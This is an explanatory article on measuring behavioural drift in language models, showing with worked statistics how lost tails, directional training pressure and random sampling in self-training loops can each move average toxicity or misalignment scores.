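# Tail loss in skewed distributions mistaken for directional behavioural drift

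## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to drift?

Behavioural drift is a change, from one version of a language model to the next, in how the model tends to respond, such as how often its answers are abusive, flatter the user, help with a dangerous request or lean to one side in politics. Developers usually change a model after release. They train it further for special tasks or replace it with a new version under the same name. Kaplan (2026) observes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that they also increasingly train models on their own filtered outputs. Each of these steps alters the model's parameters, and so can alter behaviour that nobody intended to change.

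Researchers usually look for drift by scoring many outputs from the old and new models and comparing the average scores. For many commonly used scores, a change in the average does not reliably show that something in the training pushed the model in that direction. A few unusual outputs can account for much of the average, and those outputs can disappear for reasons unrelated to their scores.

### A score with a long tail

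Toxicity is the standard example. The usual test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 web sentences cut in half. The model continues the first half of each sentence, and a classifier, most often Google Jigsaw's Perspective, scores the continuation from 0 to 1. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) treats that score as the share of readers who would find the text toxic, and uses the mean score to compare versions of a model.

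Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran the test on GPT-2 Small, an early model with 117 million parameters. Of its continuations, 95.8% scored below 0.5 for toxicity, most of them close to zero, and the remaining 4.2% were spread above that. Newer language models show a similar pattern. Most outputs of the eight models in *TrustGPT* (2023) also had minimal toxicity, though one model produced a good deal of text above 0.6.

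To see how this shape affects an average, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 958 score 0.03 and 42 score 0.70. Surana and colleagues found this split, but the two scores are invented. The mean is 0.058. The 958 ordinary answers and the 42 toxic ones each contribute about 0.029, so half of the mean comes from about one answer in 24.

Toxicity is a behavioural metric, a number attached to each output of a model and usually reported as an average over many outputs. The score distribution is how often each value occurs. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, and the median is the middle score when they are sorted, here 0.03. The quantile at level *q* is the value at or below which a fraction *q* of the scores lies, so the median is the quantile at 0.5. In the example, the quantile at 0.95 is still 0.03, but the quantile at 0.96 is 0.70. The tail of a distribution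 is its rare extreme part, and the bulk is the common remainder. A distribution is skewed when its rare extreme values lie mostly on one side. Here, those values pull the mean up to 0.058, above the median of 0.03.

Rates of rare behaviour have the same property, because a rate is also an average. If a judge scores each misaligned answer 1 and every other answer 0, a misalignment rate of 0.4% is a mean score of 0.004, with one 1 for every 249 zeros.

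### Training a model on its own outputs

Much of the research on drift across versions concerns the self-training loop, in which developers train a model on the outputs of its predecessor, again and again. One round, or generation, goes as follows:

1. The current model writes a large batch of outputs, usually from a set of prompts.
2. The developers may filter the batch, for instance by keeping the outputs that a rating model prefers.
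3. They train the next model on what remains, with or without older text mixed in.
4. They measure the new model in the same way as the old one and begin again.

Experiments differ in which model each round of training starts from and in whether old data is kept. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, had eight small open models write into a shared pool of 2,100 texts and retrained every model on the pool from its original weights, for five generations. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared restarting from the original weights each round with continuing from the previous round's model. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, distinguish a "replace" scheme, which keeps only the newest outputs, from an "accumulate" scheme, which keeps the original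 data and adds each new batch to it.

The best-known result about these loops is model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degenerative process in which each generation's outputs pollute the next generation's training data. The model first loses information about the tails of the original distribution (early collapse), then settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less spread (late collapse). Not everyone uses the term this way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. They also argue that the harsher predictions depend on deleting all earlier data in each round, which they consider unrealistic.

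The idea needs care when applied to behaviour, because the tails in that definition consist of improbable text, whereas the tail of a toxicity distribution consists of text with extreme scores. The two overlap only to the extent that toxic text is also improbable. Training a model on its own output can also widen the distribution of its text. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its own continuations of Wikipedia text, later generations produced more text that the original model rated as likely, but also a longer tail of text that the original would never have produced.

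### Three causes of a moving average

Some behavioural drift is real and comes from directional pressure, a process that keeps or strengthens outputs because their score is high, or because it is low. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a clear case, in which the metric is how often a model mentions goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Some of the model's outputs later went into fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit. Here too, a small share of outputs produced most of the total. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions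 per response as elsewhere (calculated here from OpenAI's percentages).

Contraction is a narrowing of the score distribution, and it needs no such preference. Its main form is tail loss, in which rare outputs become rarer or vanish from one generation to the next. The process behind it may be score-blind, treating two equally probable outputs alike whatever their scores. For example, a sampling rule that drops improbable words reduces rare text of every kind, whether abusive or archaic. But if the metric is skewed, the outputs that vanish lie mostly on one side, and the mean moves towards the bulk of the distribution. Without its 42 toxic answers, the model in the example would have a mean of 0.03, even though its ordinary answers would be unchanged.

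Chance can also move an average. Each generation learns from a finite sample, the sample never matches its source exactly, and the next generation inherits the error. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works this out for a very simple model that draws words independently according to their frequency in the existing text. If a rare form makes up a fraction μ of the text in generation *t*, then

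E[μ<sub>t+1</sub> | μ<sub>t</sub>] = μ<sub>t</sub>,

so the expected fraction in the next generation is the same as the present one. Any single run strays from that expectation all the same, upwards or downwards. This is random wandering: undirected change, from chance in sampling or training, whose sign differs between repeated runs. Riis follows the population geneticists in calling it "drift", which is a narrower use of the word than behavioural drift, a label for any change in the metric whatever its cause.

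Random wandering is hard to recognise because developers seldom see more than one run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that averaging over many training runs of a large model is computationally infeasible. Repeated runs are feasible with small models, and Liu and Han ran their basic arrangement twice with different random seeds. In the first run, common function words ("the", "of", "and") fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words over five generations. They also became rarer in the second run, but by this measure it ended 0.65 of a generation behind the first. A difference of that size between two other arrangements would therefore mean little. Kaplan asks for a more basic check, a null test comparing two independent samples from one unchanged model. If the two samples differ as much as samples from the old and new models do, there may be no drift to explain.

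### What a moved average leaves open

A change in the average therefore doesn't by itself show directional pressure. In published work, researchers often infer one from the other quickly. Proskurina and colleagues retrained a small open model on biographies it had completed itself, and an aggregate social-bias score rose from 0.509 to 1.020 over five rounds. They call this bias "self-amplification". That may be right, but the aggregate score alone can't confirm it, because the score could also rise if the model lost rare text regardless of how biased that text was, and biographies that run against the stereotype were rarer.

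Directional pressure can also make a tail disappear. Surana and colleagues then applied DExperts, a method that steers GPT-2 as it generates text. It raises the probability of words that are likely under a model trained on non-toxic comments and lowers that of words that are likely under a model trained on toxic ones. The share of continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 4.2% to zero. Although no retraining was involved, the tail disappeared because it was toxic, but a process that ignored the scores could have left much the same histogram.

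People can mistake the cause of a change even when the mathematics is fully known. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a loop that fits a bell curve to data, draws new data from the fitted curve and fits again. The spread shrinks to nothing and the tails vanish, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean wanders at random, though a casual reader would blame the lost tails. For text, Riis separates neutral loss from selection in theory, and Liu and Han split the movement of real models into route and pace. Nobody seems to have similarly separated lost tails from directional pressure for a behavioural metric such as toxicity.

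### Why the cause matters

The three causes support different forecasts. If the mean fell because a tail disappeared, it stays near 0.03 once the 42 toxic answers are gone, because this mechanism has nothing left to remove. Directional pressure can continue as long as the reward or filter stays in place and there are still differences for it to act on. If the movement was random wandering, its direction doesn't predict the direction of the next movement.

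Tail loss and directional drift also need different remedies. Qiao and colleagues show this for repeated fitting of bell curves. Without a filter, keeping the old data prevents collapse; with 200 samples a round, their formula gives a long-run expected variance of about 99% of the original. If a filter keeps only the new samples closest to some target, the mean moves all the way to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even though every earlier batch is still in the training set. So keeping old data, the usual remedy for lost diversity, fails when a filter selects for a target.

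OpenAI targeted the cause it had diagnosed by retiring the Nerdy personality, removing the reward that favoured creature words and filtering those words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the goblins appeared in it again. More human-written text might have diluted the habit, but it would have left the reward in place. Human text also doesn't necessarily reverse a change. In Liu and Han's experiment, models still changed in the same way when human text made up a quarter or half of the pool, but they lagged about 0.7 and 1.7 generations, respectively, behind those with a comparable pool without it.

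### Is the average not what counts?

For a harm score, there is a good case for focusing on the average and leaving its causes to specialists. If a toxicity score is the share of readers who would object to an answer, and each of 1,000 answers reaches one reader, a mean of 0.058 implies 58 objections on average and a mean of 0.03 implies 30. The drop of 28 expected objections is a real reduction in expected harm, whether a filter removed the toxic answers or a process that ignored the scores happened to lose them.

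Some researchers prefer to measure the worst outputs. *Aya Model* (2024) uses two such measures derived from RealToxicityPrompts. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score expected among *k* answers to one prompt, and toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of those answers scores above 0.5. These measures are suitable when one vile answer does more damage than many slightly rude ones. However, both fall when the tail of highly toxic answers disappears for any reason, so a drop in either one doesn't identify the cause.

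The average score alone is not enough to predict how a model will change with further training or to choose a remedy. Suppose the average falls from 0.058 to 0.03 in two models, in one because it lost its 42 toxic answers and in the other because training roughly halved every score. Expected harm is now equal, but another round of the same training might halve the second model's average again, while the first has no toxic tail left to lose. Training on fresh human text might restore the first model's tail and the harm that came with it, even though nobody intended to make the model more toxic.

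Surana and colleagues note that Perspective wrongly flags some African American Vernacular English as toxic. Part of a toxicity tail may therefore be dialect, and a model's average toxicity score may fall partly because the model has stopped writing in that dialect.

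## How does losing a tail move the mean?

Suppose a model stops producing the outputs in one tail of its score distribution. Let *p* be the share of outputs that used to fall in that tail, *T* their mean score and *B* the mean score of the bulk. Before the loss, the overall mean was

*M* = (1 − *p*)*B* + *pT*.

Afterwards every output comes from the bulk. If the bulk keeps its internal proportions, the new mean is *B*, and the change is

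*B* − *M* = −*p*(*T* − *B*).

For the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, *p* is 0.042 and *T* − *B* is 0.67, and their product is the 0.028 fall in the mean. Losing a low tail raises the mean instead, because *T* − *B* is then negative. The size of the change depends only on the product, so losing a tail that makes up 1% of outputs and scores 10 points above the bulk moves the mean as far as losing one that makes up 10% and scores 1 point above it.

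The same reasoning applies to a tail that shrinks without vanishing. If its share falls from *p* to *p*′ and the surviving tail outputs still average *T*, the mean changes by −(*p* − *p*′)(*T* − *B*). Halving the toxic answers, from 42 in 1,000 to 21, therefore lowers the mean half as much as removing them all. Neither formula depends on the cause of the loss.

### The top 5% of an exponential distribution

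Real scores are spread over more than the two values in that example. The exponential distribution is a convenient smooth case because its main statistics have exact formulas. Its scores start at zero, where they are most common, and become steadily rarer as they rise, with no upper limit. Toxicity scores stop at 1, so the exponential only approximates their shape. When its mean is 1, its median is 0.693, and the top 5% of outputs score above 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.

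Random Services' *The Exponential Distribution*, part of an online probability text, supplies what the deletion formula needs. The distribution is "memoryless": among outputs that exceed a given score, the excess follows the same exponential distribution as the original scores. Outputs above 2.996 therefore exceed it by 1 on average, which makes *T* equal to 3.996. The text also gives the mean of an exponential distribution with rate *r* after everything above *t* has gone:

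1/*r* − *t*·e<sup>−*rt*</sup>/(1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>).

With *r* = 1 and *t* = 2.996, this is 0.842. The deletion formula agrees, since 0.05 × (3.996 − 0.842) = 0.158.

The table shows how other common statistics change. The last column covers a case discussed below, in which the model also loses the lowest 5%.

| Statistic | Before | Top 5% lost | 5% lost at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.888 |
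| Median | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| Standard deviation | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| 10th percentile | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.151 |
| 90th percentile | 2.30 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| 99th percentile | 4.61 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| Share above 1 | 36.8% | 33.5% | 35.3% |
| Share above 2 | 13.5% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Share above 3 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Losing the top 5% of outputs lowers the median even though no output near the middle has changed. The remaining outputs are the bottom 95% of the old distribution, so the new median is the old 47.5th percentile. In general, when a fraction *p* is lost from the top, the new quantile at level *q* is the old quantile at level *q*(1 − *p*). The new 99th percentile is therefore roughly the old 94th. Scores are close together in the bulk of the distribution and far apart in the tail, so the median falls by 0.05 and the 99th percentile by 1.78.

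Threshold rates are more erratic because they depend on where the evaluator puts the threshold. If a share *S* of outputs used to exceed some score below the cut-off, the new share is (*S* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). The share above 1 drops by about a tenth of its former value, the share above 2 drops by a third, and the share above 3 falls to zero. One evaluator could truthfully report that the model's bad outputs had been eliminated, while another truthfully reported that its typical output had hardly changed.

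All of this assumes that the bulk absorbs the lost probability in proportion, which need not happen. A model that no longer gives an extreme answer to a prompt still gives some answer, which may be only a little milder. If the replacements have a mean score of *R*, the overall mean changes by −*p*(*T* − *R*). Suppose every output that would have scored above 2.996 now scores exactly 2.996, which statisticians call Winsorizing when they do it to data. The mean then falls only to 0.95, about a third as far as under deletion, and the median stays at 0.693.

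### When both tails disappear

A process that removes rare outputs of every kind could remove very low scores as well as very high ones. In the exponential example, cutting 5% of outputs from each tail leaves the median unchanged, since the cuts remove as many outputs below it as above it. But the mean falls from 1 to 0.888.

The reason is that the two tails lie at different distances from what remains. The lost high outputs averaged 3.996, which is 3.108 above the new mean. The lost low outputs averaged 0.025, only 0.862 below it. Applying the deletion formula to both tails gives

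−0.05 × (3.108 − 0.862) = −0.112.

Losing the low tail has little effect on the mean because the lowest values can't be far below the bulk. If the model had lost only its lowest 5%, the mean would have risen to at most 1.051, whereas losing the highest 5% lowered it to 0.842.

In a symmetric distribution, the two distances are equal, so the contributions cancel. Statisticians rely on this when they use a trimmed mean, which is the average of the observations left after deleting equal numbers of the smallest and largest. Simon Fraser University's *Trimmed and Winsorized Means* notes that a trimmed mean is an unbiased estimate of the population mean if the distribution is symmetric. Cutting 5% from each end of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.789 and leaves the mean at 0.

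A one-sided loss, however, moves the mean even when the distribution is symmetric. If only the top 5% of that normal distribution disappears, its mean falls by 0.109. An average can therefore move because either the original score distribution or the loss was lopsided.

### How a score-blind rule acquires a direction

If a model has three possible outputs that score 0, 1 and 10, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, its mean score is 0.65. Squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares gives new probabilities that also add up to 1.

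| Probability before | Probability after | Score | Mirrored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.962 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 0.034 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 10 | 0 |
| **Mean before** | | **0.65** | **9.35** |
| **Mean after** | | **0.07** | **9.93** |

*Hierarchical Maximum Entropy via the Renormalization Group* (2025) defines this operation for any positive exponent and notes that statistical physicists call the result the escort distribution. An exponent above 1 moves probability from rare outputs to common ones, and several steps in a self-training loop can do the same. The calculation does not use the scores, but the mean drops by almost nine-tenths because the rarest output has the highest score. With the scores reversed, the same rule and the same probabilities raise the mean by the same amount. An exponent below 1 has the opposite effect, so taking square roots instead of squares raises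 the original mean from 0.65 to 1.74.

For squaring, the movement has a compact formula:

change in mean = Cov(score, probability) / E[probability].

The covariance and the expectation both weight each output by the probability that the model produces it. In the example, the covariance is −0.385 and the expectation is 0.665, and their ratio, −0.58, equals the observed change in the mean. The mean falls if higher-scoring outputs tend to be less probable and rises if they tend to be more probable. If the most likely output scored 5, and outputs scoring 0 and 10 were equally rare, the covariance would be zero and the mean would stay at 5 however often the rule was applied.

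This formula uses the probability of each individual text, and many different texts can share a score. With the same score distribution, the 80% of outputs scoring 0 might consist of 800 different texts and the 15% scoring 1 of 150 texts, each with a probability of 0.001. If the 5% scoring 10 is a single stock insult, that insult is fifty times as probable as any other text. Squaring the probabilities raises its share from 5% to 72%, and the mean rises from 0.65 to 7.29. If fifty different insults shared the 5% equally, all 1,000 texts would be equally probable, and squaring would change nothing.

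These three cases begin with identical histograms of scores and end with means of 0.07, 7.29 and 0.65. So a metric's skew alone doesn't determine how sharpening will move the mean. Predicting that also requires knowing how a text's score relates to its probability, and for abuse the relationship could be positive or negative. Sharpening would make abuse less common if it is rare and varied, but more common if it consists of a few formulaic phrases.

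### The centre of the contraction

A fall in the mean alone suggests tail loss, but a fall in both the mean and the median doesn't establish directional pressure. Equal cuts at both ends left the median unchanged, whereas losing only the top 5% lowered it slightly. Other forms of contraction can move the median further, because a distribution can narrow around its mode (its most common value), its median or its mean, and these are different points in a skewed distribution.

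The exponential distribution has its mode at 0, its median at 0.693 and its mean at 1. The table shows the effect of halving every score's distance from each of these in turn.

| Centre | New mean | New median | New standard deviation | New 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.5 | 2.30 |
| Median | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Mean | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.5 | 2.80 |

The spread shrinks by the same amount in every row. Contraction towards the median lowers only the mean, contraction towards the mean raises only the median, and contraction towards the mode halves both the mean and the median.

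Sharpening pulls a distribution towards its mode. Squaring the exponential density e<sup>−*x*</sup> gives e<sup>−2*x*</sup>, which after normalising is an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. By the scaling rule in Random Services, halving every score gives the same distribution. So if rarer scores belong to proportionally less probable texts, sharpening halves the mean, the median and every other quantile. Training that deliberately made every answer half as toxic would have the same effect. No statistic computed from the scores could then distinguish the two causes, and an analyst using the median test would wrongly report directional pressure when sharpening was the cause.

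Research on model collapse doesn't settle whether a model that loses its tails should move towards the mean, the median or the mode. Qiao and colleagues write that, for a bell curve, the model ignores extreme values and gravitates towards the mean. But all three centres of a bell curve are at the same point, so the description could apply to any of them. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by removing noise from a random starting point. It examines whether repeated training on a mix of real and generated data converges to a particular distribution, which would show where the process leads. It also finds that just one of four sources of error in training and sampling is enough to move the model progressively away from the real data. That finding doesn't establish whether toxicity or any other score rises or falls, which depends on how the score varies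 between the real data and the distribution where repeated training ends up.

### The scale of the score

Whether the mean moves also depends on the scale used. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the scores follow a normal curve. By a formula from Random Services, the mean score is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. If the median stays at 1, so that μ is 0, and σ falls from 1 to 0.5, the mean score falls by 31%, from 1.65 to 1.13. The mean of the logarithms stays at 0.

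Both results are correct. The 90th percentile drops from 3.60 to 1.90, while the 10th rises from 0.28 to 0.53. On the original scale, the drop at the top is about seven times the rise at the bottom, so the average falls. On the log scale, the two changes are the same size and cancel.

The difficulty is plainer when the score is a ratio, such as the number of hostile words in an answer divided by the number of friendly ones. The reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal with the same σ, so when answers become less varied in both respects, the average ratio of hostile to friendly words and the average ratio of friendly to hostile words both fall from 1.65 to 1.13. From the same outputs, an analyst using the first ratio would wrongly conclude that the model had become less hostile, and an analyst using the second would wrongly conclude that it had become less friendly.

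Changing the scale can reverse the sign of the shift in the mean. When an exponential distribution loses 5% at each end, its mean falls from 1 to 0.888, but the mean of its logarithms rises from −0.577 to −0.496. Logarithms stretch out the region near zero, so losing the low tail, which barely changes the original mean, changes the mean of the logarithms more than losing the high tail does.

Economists have met this problem in surveys of well-being. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2016) point out that answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" give an order but no distances, so any rescaling that preserves the order represents them equally well. In one of their invented examples, 20% of group A are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy, against 28%, 53% and 19% of group B. Normal curves fitted to these answers give B a higher mean (0.60 against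 0.50) but also a larger standard deviation (0.68 against 0.59). Below the 13th percentile, B's members are less happy than A's at the same percentile. A scale that gives enough weight to differences among the unhappiest people therefore gives A the higher mean. With these means and standard deviations, the transformation −e<sup>−*cx*</sup> does so once *c* exceeds about 1.75 (calculated here).

A ranking holds under every such rescaling exactly when one distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over the other, meaning that none of its quantiles is lower than the matching quantile of the other and at least one is higher. Bond and Lang prove that two normal curves with different spreads never meet this condition. This matters for contraction, which by definition changes the spread. If a score is approximately normal on some scale and its spread shrinks from one generation to the next,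 some other scale that keeps the scores in the same order reverses the ranking of the averages.

This matters less when the metric has a natural unit. If a toxicity score counts the readers who object, there is no reason to care about the average of its logarithm. A sycophancy rating from 1 to 10 has no such unit unless someone supplies one. Averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 8 to 9, which is hard to justify. Bond and Lang consider a similar problem with happiness scales and discuss tying the scale to some outcome. They warn that the conclusion may depend on the outcome chosen, and ask why one would not simply measure the outcome itself.

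### Lower scores and downward pressure

Dominance gives "scores went down" a clear meaning that holds on every scale with the same ordering, but it can't show that anything favoured low scores. When the exponential distribution loses its top 5%, each quantile of what remains equals a lower quantile of the original, so the original dominates. The mean therefore falls on any increasing scale, and on the log scale it goes from −0.577 to −0.679. Squaring the probabilities in the first three-score example also lowers the scores in this sense. The share of outputs scoring 0 rises from 80% to 96%, and the share scoring 1 or less rises from 95% to 99.6%. The same rule would have raised the scores, by the same test, if the labels had been reversed.

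Directional pressure and tail loss can produce the same fall in toxicity in the same model, but their effects would differ if the labels were reversed so that the rare outputs were the mild ones. A reward for low toxicity would still favour low toxicity, whereas a rule that favours probable text would push toxicity up.

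## Can random sampling alone make an average fall?

Random sampling alone can make an average fall in most runs of a self-training loop, even though the average over all possible runs doesn't change. Suppose each generation of a model reproduces the proportions in a finite random sample of its predecessor's outputs, with no preference among them. The expected mean score then stays the same from one generation to the next. But if the score has a long upper tail, the mean falls in most runs and rises in a few by enough to balance those falls.

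### A rare behaviour and 30 training samples

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 1% of its outputs. Those outputs score 100 and all others score 0, so the mean is 1. The next model trains on 30 random outputs and reproduces their proportions exactly.

| Copies of the behaviour among 30 samples | Share of runs | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 22.4% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.7 |
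| 3 or more | 0.3% | 10 or more |

No run keeps the mean of 1, because even one copy in a sample of 30 is 3.3% of the sample. The behaviour disappears in 74% of runs. In the other 26%, its share averages 3.8%, so across all runs it still averages 1% of outputs (0.26 × 3.8%) and the mean score is still 1.

After a second such round, 82.5% of runs have lost the behaviour, and its share in the remaining runs averages 5.7%. A researcher who saw one of the remaining runs might well report that the model was amplifying the behaviour.

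Reversing the scores reverses the typical change, as it did for sharpening. If the behaviour scored 0 and everything else scored 100, the mean would rise from 99 to 100 in 74% of runs.

The risk of losing a behaviour depends on the average number of copies in a sample, which is 0.3 in this example. Training sets are usually much larger than 30, but a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs also averages 0.3 copies in a sample of 3,000, and it also vanishes in 74% of runs. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of outputs, a sample of 3,000 makes complete loss after one generation practically impossible, and about 48% of runs show a fall and 45% a rise.

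### The Wright-Fisher model

Population geneticists worked out the mathematics of this process in the 1930s. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, describe the standard version, the Wright-Fisher model. A population contains *N* copies of a gene, in several variants. The next generation consists of *N* copies drawn at random from the current generation, with each copy put back after it is drawn. Every copy has the same chance of reproducing, whatever its variant. In a self-training loop, the copies correspond to training outputs and the variants to kinds of output.

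If a variant has frequency *x*, its number of copies in the next generation follows a binomial distribution with *N* trials and success probability *x*. The expected value of its next frequency, *x*′, is therefore *x*, as in Riis's word model. The variance of *x*′ is *x*(1 − *x*)/*N*, and the variant disappears in one generation with probability (1 − *x*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For the behaviour above, this probability is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 0.74.

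Mathematicians call a random process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Dawson (2017), in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*, notes that each variant's frequency in the Wright-Fisher model is a martingale and eventually reaches either 0 or 1. The expected final frequency therefore equals the starting frequency, *x*, and since the final frequency can only be 0 or 1, the variant takes over the whole population with probability *x*. In the example, 99% of runs end with a mean of 0 and 1% end with a mean of 100.

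The mean score is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it is a martingale too. Diversity is not. One measure of it is the probability that two outputs drawn at random, with replacement, differ in whether they show the behaviour, which is 2*x*(1 − *x*). Its expected value in the next generation follows from the mean and variance above:

E[2*x*′(1 − *x*′)] = 2(*x* − *x*² − *x*(1 − *x*)/*N*) = 2*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 1/*N*).

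Sampling therefore removes an average of 1/*N* of the diversity per generation. With 30 training outputs, expected diversity halves in about 20 generations. With 3,000, it takes about 2,080 generations, far more than in any self-training experiment described so far. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues derive the corresponding fraction for organisms with two copies of each gene, which is 1/(2*N*) because *N* individuals carry 2*N* copies.

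Keeping earlier text in the training pool also slows the process. Riis calculates that when each round replaces a fraction α of the text, the variance of a step is multiplied by α². If the 30 new outputs replaced only half of the pool, a batch without the behaviour would lower the behaviour's share to 0.5% instead of zero. The share would still fall in 74% of runs, but none would lose the behaviour in a single round.

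### The typical run and the average over runs

The earlier toxicity example starts with a mean of 0.058. If a neutral loop runs until only one kind of answer remains, the mean ends at 0.03 in 95.8% of runs and at 0.70 in the other 4.2%, so the average over runs is still 0.058. More generally, the final score is a random draw from the original score distribution, so the share of runs that end below the starting mean equals the share of original outputs that scored below it. That share is usually more than half in a right-skewed distribution.

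A single published run is therefore likely to show a decline even when nothing pushes scores down. Several runs may give the same impression. In five independent runs of the 30-sample example, there is an 89% chance that the behaviour vanishes in at least three. The average of the five is still below 1 in 56% of cases, because the rare high runs that would raise it are often missing.

Counting how many runs fell is particularly misleading. In the example, about 15 of 20 runs should lose the behaviour. A researcher who assumed that rises and falls were equally likely would calculate a probability of about 4% for a split at least that uneven, and might conclude that something favoured low scores. Averaging the runs avoids this mistake but requires many of them. The mean score after one generation has a standard deviation of 1.8 between runs, so reducing the standard error of the average to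 0.2 takes about 83 runs. Replicate runs can test for random wandering only if the analysis allows for falls being more likely than rises.

### Repeatedly fitting a curve

Generative models usually fit a smooth distribution to their training data rather than copying outputs one by one. The simplest case is the bell-curve loop described earlier, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* treats as a random walk. If the curve's standard deviation stays fixed at 1 and each round uses *n* samples, the estimated mean after *T* rounds has variance *T*/*n*. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the estimated mean is typically about one standard deviation from where it began, and it is equally likely to have moved up or down.

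Suppose the mean is fixed and each round estimates only the variance. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the expected variance never changes. Most runs still lose their spread, because equal gains and losses don't cancel out under repeated multiplication. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by a factor of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original variance, even though the two factors average 1.

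*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports 10,000 simulated runs of this process, with 100 samples per round and a starting variance of 1. The variance had fallen to 0.05 or less in roughly 10% of runs after 100 rounds, and in more than 70% after 500 rounds. In at least one run, however, it had risen above 10,000. Because the expected error depends heavily on a few such runs, which developers are unlikely to see, the paper defines collapse by what almost all runs do.

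The mean of a skewed score can behave like this variance. If a model refits an exponential distribution in each generation, the new mean is the sample average, so the old mean is again multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. With 30 samples a round and a starting mean of 1, about 52% of runs have a mean below 1 after one round, and about 66% do after 20 rounds. The median run then has a mean of 0.72, while the average over runs is still 1 (calculated here). The asymmetry is much weaker than in the all-or-nothing example and builds up over many rounds. An exponential distribution's median and other quantiles are proportional to its mean, so several low sample averages can lower the entire distribution without any preference for low scores.

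### Errors that favour one direction

All of these results assume that the fitting method is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero. A biased method's errors accumulate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* compares two ways to estimate the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The unbiased method averages 100 samples, while the biased method averages 200 samples and then adds 1/√200, or about 0.07. Both have the same expected squared error in a single round.

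Over 100 rounds, the unbiased estimate wanders by about 1 in either direction. The biased estimate rises by about 7 on average, with a random variation of 0.7 around that path (calculated here). In the paper's simulations, the biased method also moved away from the true value faster.

An unbiased method avoids collapse if the sample size grows slightly faster than the number of rounds. The biased method above needs a sample size that grows faster than the square of the number of rounds, even though its bias shrinks as samples are added. If the bias stays the same at every sample size, no amount of data prevents collapse. A steady reward for some behaviour would act like such a constant bias, so adding training outputs would reduce random wandering but not the effect of the reward.

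Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already applied the genetics of selection to image models in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*. They repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on its own pictures. The guidance scale, which controls how strongly a picture follows its prompt, was the most influential setting. High guidance produced repetitive patterns and saturated colours, and low guidance produced blur.

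To explain this, they treated the amount of fine detail in a picture as a trait under selective breeding. The breeder's equation says that the mean trait changes by

change in mean = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the mean of the individuals chosen to reproduce minus the mean of all candidates. Heritability is the fraction of the trait's variance that offspring can inherit. The remaining variance is new in each generation and keeps the population from becoming uniform. Yoon and colleagues prove that if selection removes a fixed fraction from each end of a bell curve every generation, and removes more from one end than the other, the mean eventually moves by a constant amount per generation while the variance settles at a positive level.

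For example, if only the top 5% reproduce and the fresh variation has a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation settles at about 1.08 and the mean rises by about 0.31 per generation for as long as selection continues (calculated here from their formula). Under neutral sampling, by contrast, the mean is not expected to move, and the variance shrinks in most runs.

Selecting the top 5% of pictures matched the change in fine detail over six rounds at high guidance, and selecting the bottom 30% matched it at low guidance. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because guidance doesn't discard pictures, so the cuts only model its effect. The researchers also chose fine detail from the many traits that guidance might affect because it showed a clear trend.

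### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

If sampling plays a large part in the loss of rare outputs, identical training set-ups should sometimes keep them and sometimes lose them. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) measured how often this happens in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. In one experiment, they trained image generators on sets of 128 small pictures of clothing, of which 20% were bags and most of the rest were T-shirts. Each new set combined fresh real pictures with pictures from the previous generator. They counted a run as a failure if the most typical bags had fallen below half their original share after six rounds.

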